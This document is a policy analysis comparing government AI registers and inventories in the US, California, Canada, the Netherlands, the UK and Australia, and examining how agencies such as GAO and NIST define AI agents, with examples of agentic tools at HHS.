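The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues against broad definitions in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025). It says the Korean definition covers many conventional programs that make predictions or recommendations without creating any new kind of risk, and could even cover statistical models in spreadsheets. ITIF also argues that terms such as "AI-based" and "adaptability" lack a clear technical meaning, so companies cannot tell what the law covers.

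Listing AI systems also burdens public agencies. Some US agencies have listed the statistical packages R and Stata as AI uses, which takes up officials' time and gives the public very little information. Minor entries also draw attention away from the systems that affect people most. The UK limits its policy partly to spare small bodies that are unlikely to use relevant tools, and Canada exempts research to avoid burdening researchers.

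ITIF would restrict the Korean definition to systems that use machine learning and rely on "parameters unknown to the provider or user". This would exclude hand-written rules and, in many cases, a regression with published weights. However, a company that trains a neural network has all of its parameters in a file, even if nobody can explain what each one does. Read literally, the definition could therefore exclude systems that ITIF wants to regulate, unless parameters count as "unknown" when only the user lacks access to them.

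The burden of a broad definition depends on the duties attached to it. The Commission says that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the AI Act, so having a system classed as AI adds little burden for most providers. Canada covers a wide range of software but adjusts the duties to the likely impact. In the April 2023 version of its directive, every system needed an impact assessment, but one at the lowest of the four levels needed no outside review or special staff training. At the two highest levels, a human had to make the final decision. These examples weaken the argument that broad definitions are too burdensome, which is strongest where a definition directly triggers expensive checks.

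The argument against narrow definitions is that they reward relabeling. A credit scorecard that Poretschkin uses as an illustration deducts 3 points for a monthly income of 4,000 and another 13 for one payment that is 30 to 59 days late, for a total of −16. With no late payments, the same applicant gains 8 points instead of losing 13 and ends up at 5. The card does not show whether an algorithm estimated these numbers from old loans or a committee agreed on them.

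The US definition covers only the scorecard with estimated weights, so an agency that wanted to avoid the inventory could fit a regression, round the weights, and have a committee adopt the result as policy. Whether the rules would then be "human-defined" is debatable, but the agency would decide first. In the EU, a developer might choose the variables by hand to stay at Level 1. Neither step would take the scorecard outside Canada's definition, because it would still assist an official's judgment.

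Documented cases of agencies doing this on purpose are hard to find. The nearest US example is the IRS, which removed entries after deciding it had mislabeled them as AI, and its officials may have sincerely believed the rules allowed it. The incentive is also weaker for advanced systems. An agency can replace a small regression with a points table and lose little accuracy, but it cannot write out a language model as a list of rules. To avoid scrutiny of a chat assistant or an agent, officials would have to describe its job differently, for instance by calling it a drafting aid when caseworkers follow its advice.

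Definitions based on a tool's role are more exposed to that kind of relabeling. The UK test depends on whether a tool's influence is "significant", so officials have some room to play that influence down. Canada's definition leaves less room because it covers any tool that provides information to an officer, but this means it also covers many tools that hardly matter.

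## Do registers in other places catch more?

Registers in other places catch more in some respects. The Dutch register includes rule-based software, which OMB excludes. Canada's includes systems at its defense department, whose US counterpart publishes no inventory. But outside checks found gaps in Canada, the Netherlands, Australia and California. The largest was in California, where the law covers any statistical tool that helps an official make an important decision about someone, yet in the first year every agency that replied said it had none.

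### California's empty inventory

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) requires the state's Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reproduces the definition of an automated decision system. The system must derive from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, and it must issue a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces an official's discretion and materially affects people. Spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases are exempt.

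Such a system is high-risk if the decision has "a legal or similarly significant effect". The statute's examples include housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. It has no equivalent of the US principal-basis test, so a system can be high-risk even if its output only assists the decision.

For the first inventory, the department emailed instructions to the technology chiefs of 204 agencies, and 198 replied by or soon after the August 30, 2024 deadline. None reported a high-risk system. The six that didn't answer included the Secretary of State and two California State University campuses.

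The news outlet CalMatters (2025) named two systems that seemed to fit the definition. The corrections department uses COMPAS, a scoring tool that critics say is racially biased, to assess people entering and leaving prison. The Employment Development Department used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud, and in the last days of 2020 paused benefits for 1.1 million people. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

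Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, replied that agencies interpret the law for themselves. "I only know what they report back up to us," he told CalMatters. The employment department refused to say whether it still used the fraud software, saying the answer could help criminals. CalMatters also pointed out that legislative staff had estimated that assessing similar systems under a separate bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat could not fully explain the contradiction but suggested that agencies might be considering systems for the future.

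The survey covered only the previous year, so the 2020 episode does not prove that the employment department answered wrongly. The evidence against the corrections department is stronger. In June 2026 it declared that it was using COMPAS, and according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), it had used the tool for at least a decade.

### California's second attempt

That declaration was part of the second inventory, in which four agencies reported eight systems. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six in use, one in development and one that the agency had discontinued:

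| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores a prisoner's needs and guides a rehabilitation plan |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Rates the risk of a felony arrest within three years of release |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends responses to parole violations, and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams |
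| Turnitin AI writing detector | State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment Development | Sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer (in development) | Cannabis Control | Uses an OpenAI model to check whether packaging appeals to children |
| Customized GPT for job applications (discontinued) | State University | Helped identify applicants who met minimum qualifications |

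These entries are more informative than most in the US inventory, where descriptions are typically one sentence long, according to *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). For example, they show that a prisoner with the top score of 5 on the static risk assessment cannot join the state's community reentry programs. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. The university's entry on Turnitin includes studies that found false positives, especially for writers whose first language is not English.

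The statutory definition did not change between the two surveys, so the increase from zero to eight needs another explanation. According to KPBS, the technology department credited a more thorough review, including meetings with agencies. But under the procedure the department describes, staff interviewed only agencies that had already declared a high-risk system. Such interviews can remove mistaken entries, but they can't find a system whose owner answered "none". The detailed instructions, a second chance to report after the deadline, or the bad publicity from the year before may have contributed more to the increase.

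Ten of the 175 agencies that submitted surveys initially declared at least one system, but the interviews led six of them to withdraw all their entries, seven systems in total. Most of these withdrawals look reasonable. The withdrawn systems included a cybersecurity tool, two systems for transportation research and a camera system with its automated features switched off. A health agency withdrew a funding portal partly because it uses no machine learning, statistics or analytics to determine eligibility. California's definition therefore leaves out some hand-written rules, as the US definition does.

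The statute introduces its six areas with the word "including", which suggests they are examples, and the employment department reported its fraud software under unemployment insurance, which is not one of the six. But agencies may also read the six areas as a complete list. The technology department notes that they do not include tax-related systems, so a tax agency that read the list as complete could answer "none" even if it used a tool to select people for audits.

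Other AI is missing because the law doesn't cover it. KPBS noted the absence of Poppy, an assistant that helps state employees draft documents and research policy, and of the State University's contract for ChatGPT. Neither product is necessarily a decision system, though an official could use either to assess a person. The law also exempts the courts and the University of California. According to LAist, courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI tool that drafts orders. The governor separately ordered an inventory of high-risk generative AI in 2023, but the technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, citing security.

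The inventory duty runs until 2029. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 719* (2026) analyzes a bill that would extend it to January 1, 2032.

### Canada's two lists

Canada publishes algorithmic impact assessments for automated decision systems and, since November 2025, a register of AI in general. To complete an assessment, a department answers an online questionnaire that produces a score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets the impact level by the percentage of possible points: up to 25% for Level I, 50% for Level II, 75% for Level III, and anything higher for Level IV. A department's safeguards do not change a project's level. The department must publish the assessment and update it when the system's functions or uses change.

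In April 2024 only 18 assessments were public. By then Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had compiled a database of 303 automated tools, 95% of them in federal agencies, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. She spent two years, with some help, assembling it from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests.

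The government replied that the assessments cover only uses with a direct impact on individuals or businesses. That explains some of the gap, since Redden's database includes software that finds marine mammals in aerial photographs. Some of the tools she listed may also have been out of use, because her sources often didn't indicate whether a system was still running. The 285 tools without an assessment therefore can't all be counted as violations. However, the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments covered systems at a single department, immigration.

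Canada's new register is much larger, with over 400 systems from 42 institutions, some dating back to 1994 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). It leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers, much as the US lets agencies report common products in bulk.

Officials assembled the first version of the register from existing records instead of surveying departments from scratch. These records included impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, according to the Government of Canada (2025), and departments then confirmed the data. A system absent from these records could therefore be missing from the register without anyone having decided to omit it. Institutions could also choose whether to include pilots.

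In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries in the register. They counted over 200 federal departments and agencies, so roughly four in five do not appear in it. Some of these may use no AI, but the register does not show which. Of the listed systems, 86% serve internal purposes, 44% are in development and 39% are in production. About a fifth use personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify how the system uses data.

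Das and colleagues also coded what the descriptions revealed about people's role in each system. They found much about technical capabilities and efficiency but little about how staff learn to use a tool, when they may overrule it or how often it makes mistakes. For example, the entry on a tool that verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers mentions only that the automation applies "when certain criteria are met". Das and colleagues studied only the descriptions, so a department may have safeguards it didn't describe.

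A better form may be part of the remedy. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa proposes recording whether a person oversees each system and at what point, and linking each entry to its impact assessment. She also suggests that whether generative AI is reported should depend on how regularly officials use it. An employee who uses AI once to summarize a background article would not need to report it, but a tribunal that routinely uses it to summarize evidence should.

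Canada plans to publish a second version of the register by the end of 2026. In June the work was on schedule, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

### The Dutch register and its auditors

The Dutch Algorithm Register covers algorithms whether or not they count as AI, and includes municipalities as well as national bodies. One entry describes a decision tree, built from business rules, that helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to examine first.

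Each organization decides which of its algorithms to publish, under government guidance that prioritizes high-risk AI and "impactful" algorithms. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,421 descriptions in April 2026, up 37% from 1,034 in July 2025. The number of participating organizations reached 513 in May.

The best check of the register is the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (October 2024). The auditors asked 70 government organizations which AI systems they used or had used, and all replied. They named 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. For more than half of the systems, the organizations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The auditors also found that organizations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

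The 5% figure makes the register look worse than it was, because 167 of the 433 systems were experiments and others were no longer in use. The full Dutch text of the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* counts 120 in use at the time. Five percent of 433 is about 22 systems, so even if all 22 were in use, the register would have covered only about 18% of the 120.

The auditors may have missed some AI, because they too relied on what organizations told them. NL Times (2024) reported that the auditors did not cover military and intelligence systems or employees' ad hoc use of programs such as ChatGPT.

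A member of parliament asked why only 5% of the systems were public, when the government had created the register in response to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The government answered that not every AI system has to be in the register (Tweede Kamer, 2025). After several motions for faster progress, departments promised that by the end of 2025 they would register the high-risk AI systems they used, according to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

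The Dutch register also covers algorithms other than high-risk AI, and without them it would have contained nothing from the tax administration. The tax administration told parliament that it had no algorithms in category A (high-risk AI) but 84 in category B (impactful algorithms). It had dealt with 39 of these, grouping some together, and published 35 entries, according to the Tweede Kamer.

### The UK's transparency records

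The UK introduced its standard for recording algorithmic tools in November 2021, a year after an algorithm for estimating exam grades favored private school students. Public bodies decide which of their tools qualify by either influencing public decisions or interacting directly with the public. For each one, they write a plain summary for general readers and a more technical account for experts, according to the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

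Publication was voluntary at first. It became mandatory for central government departments and associated public bodies in 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The government then promised to publish records by the end of that year for all in-scope tools that departments had identified as of March. The article reports that the government kept this promise and that there were 125 published records in 2026.

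Departments could meet that target without a complete list, because it covered only tools they had already identified. It also left out any tool a department adopted after March 2025 and the departments' associated public bodies, even though the mandatory policy covers those bodies.

### Australia's statements

Since February 2025, Australia has required each federal agency covered by its AI policy to publish a statement on how it approaches and uses AI, and to update it at least once a year. Agencies do not have to publish a list of individual systems, so they can comply without naming every tool they use.

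Researchers led from the University of Sydney checked compliance in two stages, beginning six months after the policy took effect. They first ran the kind of web searches a member of the public might try, then worked through official lists of agencies. They could find no statement for 30 potentially covered bodies, according to *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026). The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, considers some of the 30 exempt, so the researchers identified at most 30 missing statements. The dispute arose partly because there was no explicit list of the bodies the policy binds.

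The research center ADM+S's announcement, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), reports that many agencies' published statements were hard to find or not meaningful to readers. According to Johnson, some agencies that used AI left mandatory items out of their statements. The researchers recommended publishing all statements in one place and considering consequences for agencies that fail to comply.

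ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a separate project that saves successive versions of each statement and compares them. The comparisons can reveal when an agency deletes a description of its AI, but not whether the description was complete.

### Why raw counts mislead

The totals measure different things:

| List | What it counts | Who decides what goes on it | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
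| US federal inventory | AI use cases | Each agency | 3,611 (2025 edition) |
| Canadian register | AI systems | Central officials, using existing records that departments confirm | 409 (November 2025) |
| Canadian impact assessments | Automated decision systems | Each department | 18 (April 2024) |
| UK records | Algorithmic tools that influence public decisions or deal with the public | Each public body | 125 (2026) |
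| Dutch register | Algorithms, including rule-based ones | Each national or local body | 1,421 (April 2026) |
| Australian statements | Agencies' general use of AI | Each agency | No count of systems |
| California inventory | High-risk automated decision systems | Each agency | 8, of which 6 in use (June 2026) |

Suppose a benefits department licenses one language model and uses it to summarize long reports, answer the public's questions and score claims for fraud. A US agency would file individual entries for the question answering and the fraud scoring, and certify the summaries as a common commercial use. A UK department would probably need to record the same two uses. Canada's register might list a single system, and California's inventory would include only the fraud scoring. An Australian department would describe its general approach in a statement, which wouldn't add to any count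 of systems.

Whether Canada's register or the UK's looks larger depends on which systems are counted. Canada lists more than three times as many systems as the UK has records. But if 86% of Canada's systems are internal, only about 57 are not, fewer than half the UK's 125 records. Leaving out internal systems makes the comparison flawed too, because an internal tool can still affect the public. Canada's border agency, for example, uses a model to score the risk of packages, and a similar British tool might well need a record.

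### Scope, enforcement or staffing?

Scope explains much of the difference between registers. Canada went from 18 published assessments to 409 register entries largely because the register isn't limited to systems that help make decisions about people. The Dutch total includes algorithms used by municipalities and algorithms made of hand-written rules. The clearest example is the tax administration's 84 impactful algorithms, none of which are classed as high-risk AI.

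But scope cannot explain why registers contain less than their own rules require. California's corrections department gave opposite answers about COMPAS under the same definition. In the first survey, 97% of California agencies responded, so the problem was not a failure to respond. The technology department accepted their answers, and nobody with the power to correct them compared them with systems the press had already described.

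Outside pressure seems to have helped, though the evidence is circumstantial. California's agencies declared systems after critical news coverage, Dutch registrations rose after an audit and several parliamentary motions, and British departments had a public deadline. Agencies were also adopting more software during these years, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Australia's policy was mandatory, but the researchers still found missing and inadequate statements, which suggests that a mandate is not enough without follow-up.

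People affected by a decision can provide another check. Sanders and Schneier point to a French law of 2016 that requires agencies that automate an administrative decision to notify the person it affects. If agencies comply, people can learn about systems that are missing from a public list.

There is less evidence that staffing explains the gaps. In the Dutch audit, 88% of organizations used no more than three AI systems, so most would have had few entries to write. An Australian agency has to write only one statement. Staffing probably matters more for large users, such as the IRS after its staff cuts or the Dutch tax administration, which had to schedule its 84 algorithms for publication in stages.

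More staff and stricter enforcement would not reveal AI that managers don't know their employees use. In Ontario, Canada, auditors examined the government's network monitoring data instead of relying only on what ministries reported. Staff had visited 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI site approved for staff, and 94% of their use of such sites was on others. The logs do not show how much of this use was for official work, but they recorded activity that no ministry would have listed as one of its AI projects.

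## How do governments and researchers define an AI agent?

Officials can reliably count AI agents in a register only if they agree on what an agent is. GAO's two-page *Science & Tech Spotlight* (September 2025) states that there is "no universally agreed upon definition of an AI agent".

GAO describes agents as systems that sense, process and act. A self-driving car, for example, scans the road for pedestrians, plans a safe path and steers. A customer service agent reads a message, works out what the customer needs and orders a replacement part. GAO adds that agents "make and adjust plans" when the user has not clearly defined the actions needed to reach a goal. Without that addition, the description would be too broad, since a thermostat also takes a reading, compares it with a setting and turns on the heat.

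GAO notes that the briefing is not an audit product and that it may revise the text as the technology advances. Parts of it are already out of date. GAO reported that the best agent in one study could complete only about 30% of software development tasks on its own. Five months later, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* described agents that write and debug code on their own for hours. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, develops technical standards within the Commerce Department.) Most definitions describe what agents do, because a definition based on how well they perform would need constant updating.

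### Agents, chatbots and scripts

GAO uses customer service to illustrate the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot can tell a customer where an order is, while an agent can work with other software to process a return.

A script with no AI can also process a product return. It checks the purchase date, emails a label and issues a refund when the warehouse scans the parcel. If a case doesn't fit the script, such as a customer wanting to exchange one item from a discounted set, the script stops or passes the case to an employee, whereas an agent can look up the terms of the discount, check the stock and decide what to do next.

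Four features therefore matter: whether the system chooses its own steps, whether it uses tools (other software, such as a search engine or a database), whether it changes anything outside the conversation, and whether it runs without a person approving each step. Systems can have some of these features and lack others:

| System | Chooses its steps | Uses tools | Changes outside records | Acts without approval at each step |
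|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only answers questions | No | No | No | Takes no actions |
| Scripted returns process | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research tool that reads the web and writes a report | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Returns agent that asks before every action | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Returns agent that works alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Almost everyone would call the first system a chatbot and the last one an agent. People disagree about the three in between, and many of the products government agencies buy fall in that middle range.

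The trade press uses the word "agent" loosely. In FedTech's *How Agentic AI in Government Can Transform Federal Operations* (2026), the industry analyst Jason Andersen says that users of an agent outline a series of steps, specify their order and set a schedule, which sounds like a script. But he also says that a user can delegate a task and hear back only when the agent has finished or is stuck, which seems much closer to GAO's account. The same article cites research for Salesforce, which sells agents, that found 82% of government organizations had deployed them. That figure is hard to interpret unless the respondents all distinguished agents from scripts in the same way.

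The distinction has legal consequences in the US because OMB's definition of AI excludes software that runs only on human-written rules, even if a vendor calls it an agent.

### What official texts require

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the most detailed US government description of AI agents in January 2026, when it asked the public for advice on making them secure. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as having at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software", the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Together they can plan and take "autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". A system may also contain several sub-agents, with software to coordinate them.

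NIST then narrowed the request to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It did not want general advice on chatbots, or on retrieval-augmented generation systems that don't act autonomously. Retrieval-augmented generation means looking up relevant passages in a set of documents and giving them to a language model to use in its answer.

GAO's and NIST's descriptions of an AI agent differ on self-driving cars. GAO uses them as a main example of an agent, although it also describes agentic AI as building on generative AI. Under NIST's description, a car that drives without a generative model is not an agent, even if it needs no human help.

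NIST used this definition to set the scope of the comments it wanted, not to propose a legal definition. It launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 but has not supplied a fuller definition there. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) refers only to "agents capable of autonomous actions" and sets out plans for voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research on how agents prove their identity. The focus on persistent changes makes sense for security, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can use its permissions to do damage. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats. But an inventory also has to show how AI affects people, and a system can harm someone without changing any records, for example by giving an official wrong information.

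In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which guides organizations that deploy agents. The framework had reached version 1.5 by May. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes agents from traditional and generative AI by their ability to "reason and take actions to complete tasks" for users. It adds that agents may be able to change their environment, for instance by updating a customer database or making a payment. In this account, a system can be an agent without that ability, though having it makes the agent riskier.

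Two Washington think tanks defined AI agents in their replies to NIST. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that the capacity for autonomous action, "rather than the underlying model itself", distinguishes an agent. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, define agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out actions affecting real-world systems "with minimal human oversight".

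| Source | Type of AI | Must an agent change things outside itself? | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Builds on generative AI, but examples include self-driving cars | It must interact with its environment | Agents can "operate autonomously" |
| NIST | At least one generative model | Yes, and the request covers only lasting changes | Agents "can be deployed with little to no human oversight" |
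| MDDI | Not specified | No, but it may be able to | People should approve actions at significant checkpoints |
| FDD | Typically one or more language models | Its tasks include actions on external systems | Agents act "without continuous human oversight" |
| Hayum and colleagues | Any AI system | Yes, real-world systems | Agents act with minimal oversight |

The last column matters most for regulation. NIST mentions that organizations may deploy agents with little oversight. Hayum and colleagues include low oversight in the definition itself, but they define an agent by what it *can* do with minimal oversight, so a closely supervised agent could still qualify. If a regulator copied their wording and an official overlooked the word "can", an organization could argue that its software was no longer an agent because an employee now clicked "approve" before each action. The software would have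 the same abilities and access as before. OMB's definition of AI avoids this problem because a system can qualify whether or not a person oversees it.

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) identifies the features that existing definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI" mention most often, then maps them to the parts of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. That definition already covers autonomy, objectives, decisions and influence on an environment. An agent can therefore be seen as an AI system in which these features are unusually pronounced, which would make agents easy to include in a law on AI but hard to separate from everything else the law covers. The terminology isn't settled either, as NIST uses "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as two names for the same systems, while the OECD examines them as separate terms.

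In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, including texts from the OECD, NIST, the European Commission and the UK's data protection regulator, with the designs of agents from six leading developers. They found technical inaccuracies in every definition. Technical accuracy is a demanding standard, though, and an inventory could work with a less precise definition if different officials applied it in the same way.

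### Degrees of autonomy

Some researchers avoid drawing a single line between agents and other software. GAO takes a similar approach, listing properties that make a system "more agentic" instead of giving a pass-fail test.

In their 2025 paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rate agents on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can affect its environment. Goal complexity is how demanding its goals are, including whether it must break them into smaller ones. Generality is the range of tasks and settings it can handle. The four ratings can reveal differences between systems that would be lost in a yes-or-no label. A self-driving car would rate high on autonomy and efficacy but low on generality, because it only drives. A web research tool would have nearly the opposite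 profile, since it can investigate almost any subject but changes very little.

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang concentrate on autonomy. Their 2025 paper *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role left to the user. Applied to software that helps an official answer requests for government records, the levels might look like this:

1. **Operator.** The official directs the work and asks the agent for help with particular steps, such as a search.
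2. **Collaborator.** The official and the agent plan together and divide the work.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads but asks the official for advice, for instance on which office might hold the files.
4. **Approver.** The agent works alone except at certain points, such as sending the reply, when it needs the official's permission.
5. **Observer.** The agent handles the request from start to finish, while the official can watch and stop it.

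Feng and his coauthors argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer could put a very capable model at the first level of autonomy or a weak one at the fifth. Singapore's guidance is compatible with this view. According to MDDI, organizations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it, and choose the points at which a person must approve an action.

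Levels like these are practical for an inventory because the official who fills in the form may not know how capable the underlying model is, but should know whether someone has to approve a letter before the software sends it. However, an official's role on paper may not match what they do in practice. MDDI warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable in the past. An approver who accepts every suggestion without reading it is effectively an observer, and the software's design would not reveal the change.

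Even with a scale, a government that wants extra checks for agents has to decide which level triggers them. Officials will disagree about systems near that level, just as they disagree about the word "agent".

### The "Agentic AI" label in the US inventory

The 2025 US inventory has a field called "AI Classification". OMB requires a single answer but does not list the options in its published guidance. The guidance never mentions agents or agentic AI, and its definitions section covers only "artificial intelligence" and "AI use case".

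The *Glossary* on an unofficial website about the Department of Homeland Security's inventory says that a field in the inventory sorts uses into agentic AI, generative AI and other approaches. The Department of Health and Human Services' inventory appears to identify agentic uses too, since FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses* used it to calculate the share of the department's agentic tools that belong to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

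The *Glossary* defines agentic AI as systems that can take "autonomous actions in the real world with limited human oversight", and gives making decisions, executing tasks and interacting with external systems as examples. The definition is reasonable, but it comes from the website, and there is no sign that OMB or Homeland Security gave it to the officials who filled in the form. Those officials may have used GAO's description, a vendor's description or their own understanding of the term.

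Vendors have a commercial reason to use the word "agent" broadly. A Salesforce executive told FedTech that agents are "autonomous digital workers", not chatbots. An official who buys a product described this way might well label it agentic, even if the office uses it only to answer questions.

### Three tools at HHS

FedScoop described several entries in HHS's 2025 inventory as agentic. Three of them show how much depends on the definition.

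The first is a CDC pilot of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that investigates a question and writes a report. According to the inventory entry, an internal study found that 94% of prompts produced successful, high-quality reports, most of them within 30 minutes. Travis Hoppe, the CDC's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that staff commonly spend three to four hours researching a subject.

The CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health*, which advises state and local health departments, distinguishes agentic research tools from traditional chatbots by their ability to ask the user clarifying questions, search the web in several steps, change their approach as they go and combine what they find into a report with citations. The CDC calls this behavior agentic and cites GAO's description in a footnote. Deep Research fits that description well because the user provides a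 question and the software decides how to investigate it.

Deep Research probably falls outside the scope of NIST's request because, as the CDC describes it, the tool reads web pages and produces a report without making lasting changes to anything outside itself. This is arguable, since NIST expressly excluded retrieval systems only if they do not act autonomously, and Deep Research does. The answer would change if the CDC let the tool email its reports or save them in an official database.

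An AI tool can do harm without changing any government records. The CDC advises health departments not to use deep research tools with personal or other sensitive data that they cannot safely expose to outside software, or for legal, clinical or ethical decisions. Yet one of its sample prompts is for having the tool review an agreement and "decide whether it is impermissible for CDC to agree to certain terms". The CDC says the prompt is meant to find issues that typically need a lawyer's review, and it wants an expert to check the output. If an official skipped that check, the tool's report could settle a legal question.

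The second entry, an agent for responding to Freedom of Information Act requests at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), was still in pre-deployment. Whether it counts as an agent depends on what HRSA allows it to do. If it only drafts letters from an official's notes, neither definition covers it. If it chooses which record systems to search and tries others when a search fails, it meets GAO's description. If it can also send replies or close requests, it meets NIST's as well. It could then wrongly tell a member of the public that no records exist before anyone at HRSA had read the reply.

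The third is a tool, also in pre-deployment, that answers staff questions about ethics policies at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It resembles the order-status chatbot that GAO gives as an example of a system that is not an agent. If it finds and summarizes the relevant policy, it is also the sort of retrieval system that NIST left out. It would become an agent under both definitions if NIH let it work out which disclosure forms an employee needs and file them.

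| Tool | GAO's description | Scope of NIST's request |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research at CDC | Agent | Probably not an agent |
| Records-request agent at HRSA | Agent if it plans its own searches | Agent only if it can also send replies or change records |
| Ethics question-answering at NIH | Probably not an agent | Probably not an agent |

Only one of the three clearly qualifies under GAO's description, and none clearly does under NIST's. HHS did not necessarily make a mistake, because OMB published no definition to follow. But someone who filtered the inventory for agentic AI would find a web research tool, a tool that might write letters and what may be an ordinary chatbot, and would learn little about which can act on its own.

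### One label for a system that is two things

Another problem with the classification field is that officials have to choose one category, even though generative and agentic AI overlap. Most current agents are built on language models, so they are both generative and agentic. Under NIST's description, every agent contains a generative model. A definition alone would not fix this problem.

This makes it harder to count either kind. Suppose a department has ten chatbots and five agents, all built on language models. If officials label the agents "agentic", a search for generative AI will find only ten of the fifteen systems. If they label some of the agents "generative", a search for agentic AI will miss those. Deep Research could reasonably go in either category, since it plans its own work and produces a written report. Two federal agencies could label it differently and both be following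 the instructions.

OMB could have avoided this. It lets officials select every answer that applies in other fields, such as the one on demographic variables.

A single label can also become outdated when an agency adds tools to software it already uses. A chatbot may become an agent as soon as it gains access to a case-management system, but OMB encourages, and does not require, agencies to update their public lists between the annual rounds.

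Even when a system is correctly labeled "agentic," readers learn little about what it is allowed to do. None of the 23 general fields covers which tools it can use, whether it can change records or send messages, or which of its actions need a person's approval. The closest is a free-text field where officials describe the system's outputs. An official could write there that an agent closes cases or sends letters, but could also write only "a summary of each case."

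## Do AI agents go unlisted or unchecked in the US federal inventory?

Few AI agents are left out of the US inventory because they fall outside the definition of AI. More often, an agent has no entry of its own because the Defense Department runs it, because an agency reports it only under a general heading such as "generating code", or because one entry covers a tool that employees use to build hundreds of agents. An agent with a public entry can still go without the mandatory checks if an official decides that its output is not a principal basis for any important decision or action.

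### How many agents does the inventory list?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the agentic entries in OMB's 2025 file by agency, stage and risk label. The nearest evidence is FedScoop's report that only a handful of uses across the government were called AI agents in the 2024 inventories. In 2025, HHS alone disclosed several, though they were a small portion of its 447 entries. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because OMB published no definition of "agentic".

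The three HHS tools that FedScoop described were all in pilot or pre-deployment, so HHS would not have to fill in the nine risk-management fields for any of them, even if it had marked them high-impact.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the IRS and the State Department have announced agents, but no one seems to have published a comparison of those announcements with the inventory, so it is unclear whether the agents are listed. A missing entry would not prove that an agency broke the rules, because the agency might have reported the agent on its consolidated list, started using it after the reporting date or lawfully withheld it. FedScoop did document an omission at HHS, but it was a public website that sends visitors to Grok, which is a chatbot rather than an agent.

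### Can an agency argue that its agent is not AI?

The statutory definition of AI explicitly includes an "intelligent software agent", and an agent built on a language model also fits other parts of the definition. An agency can't exclude an agent just because a person approves each step, since OMB's interpretation covers systems with and without human oversight.

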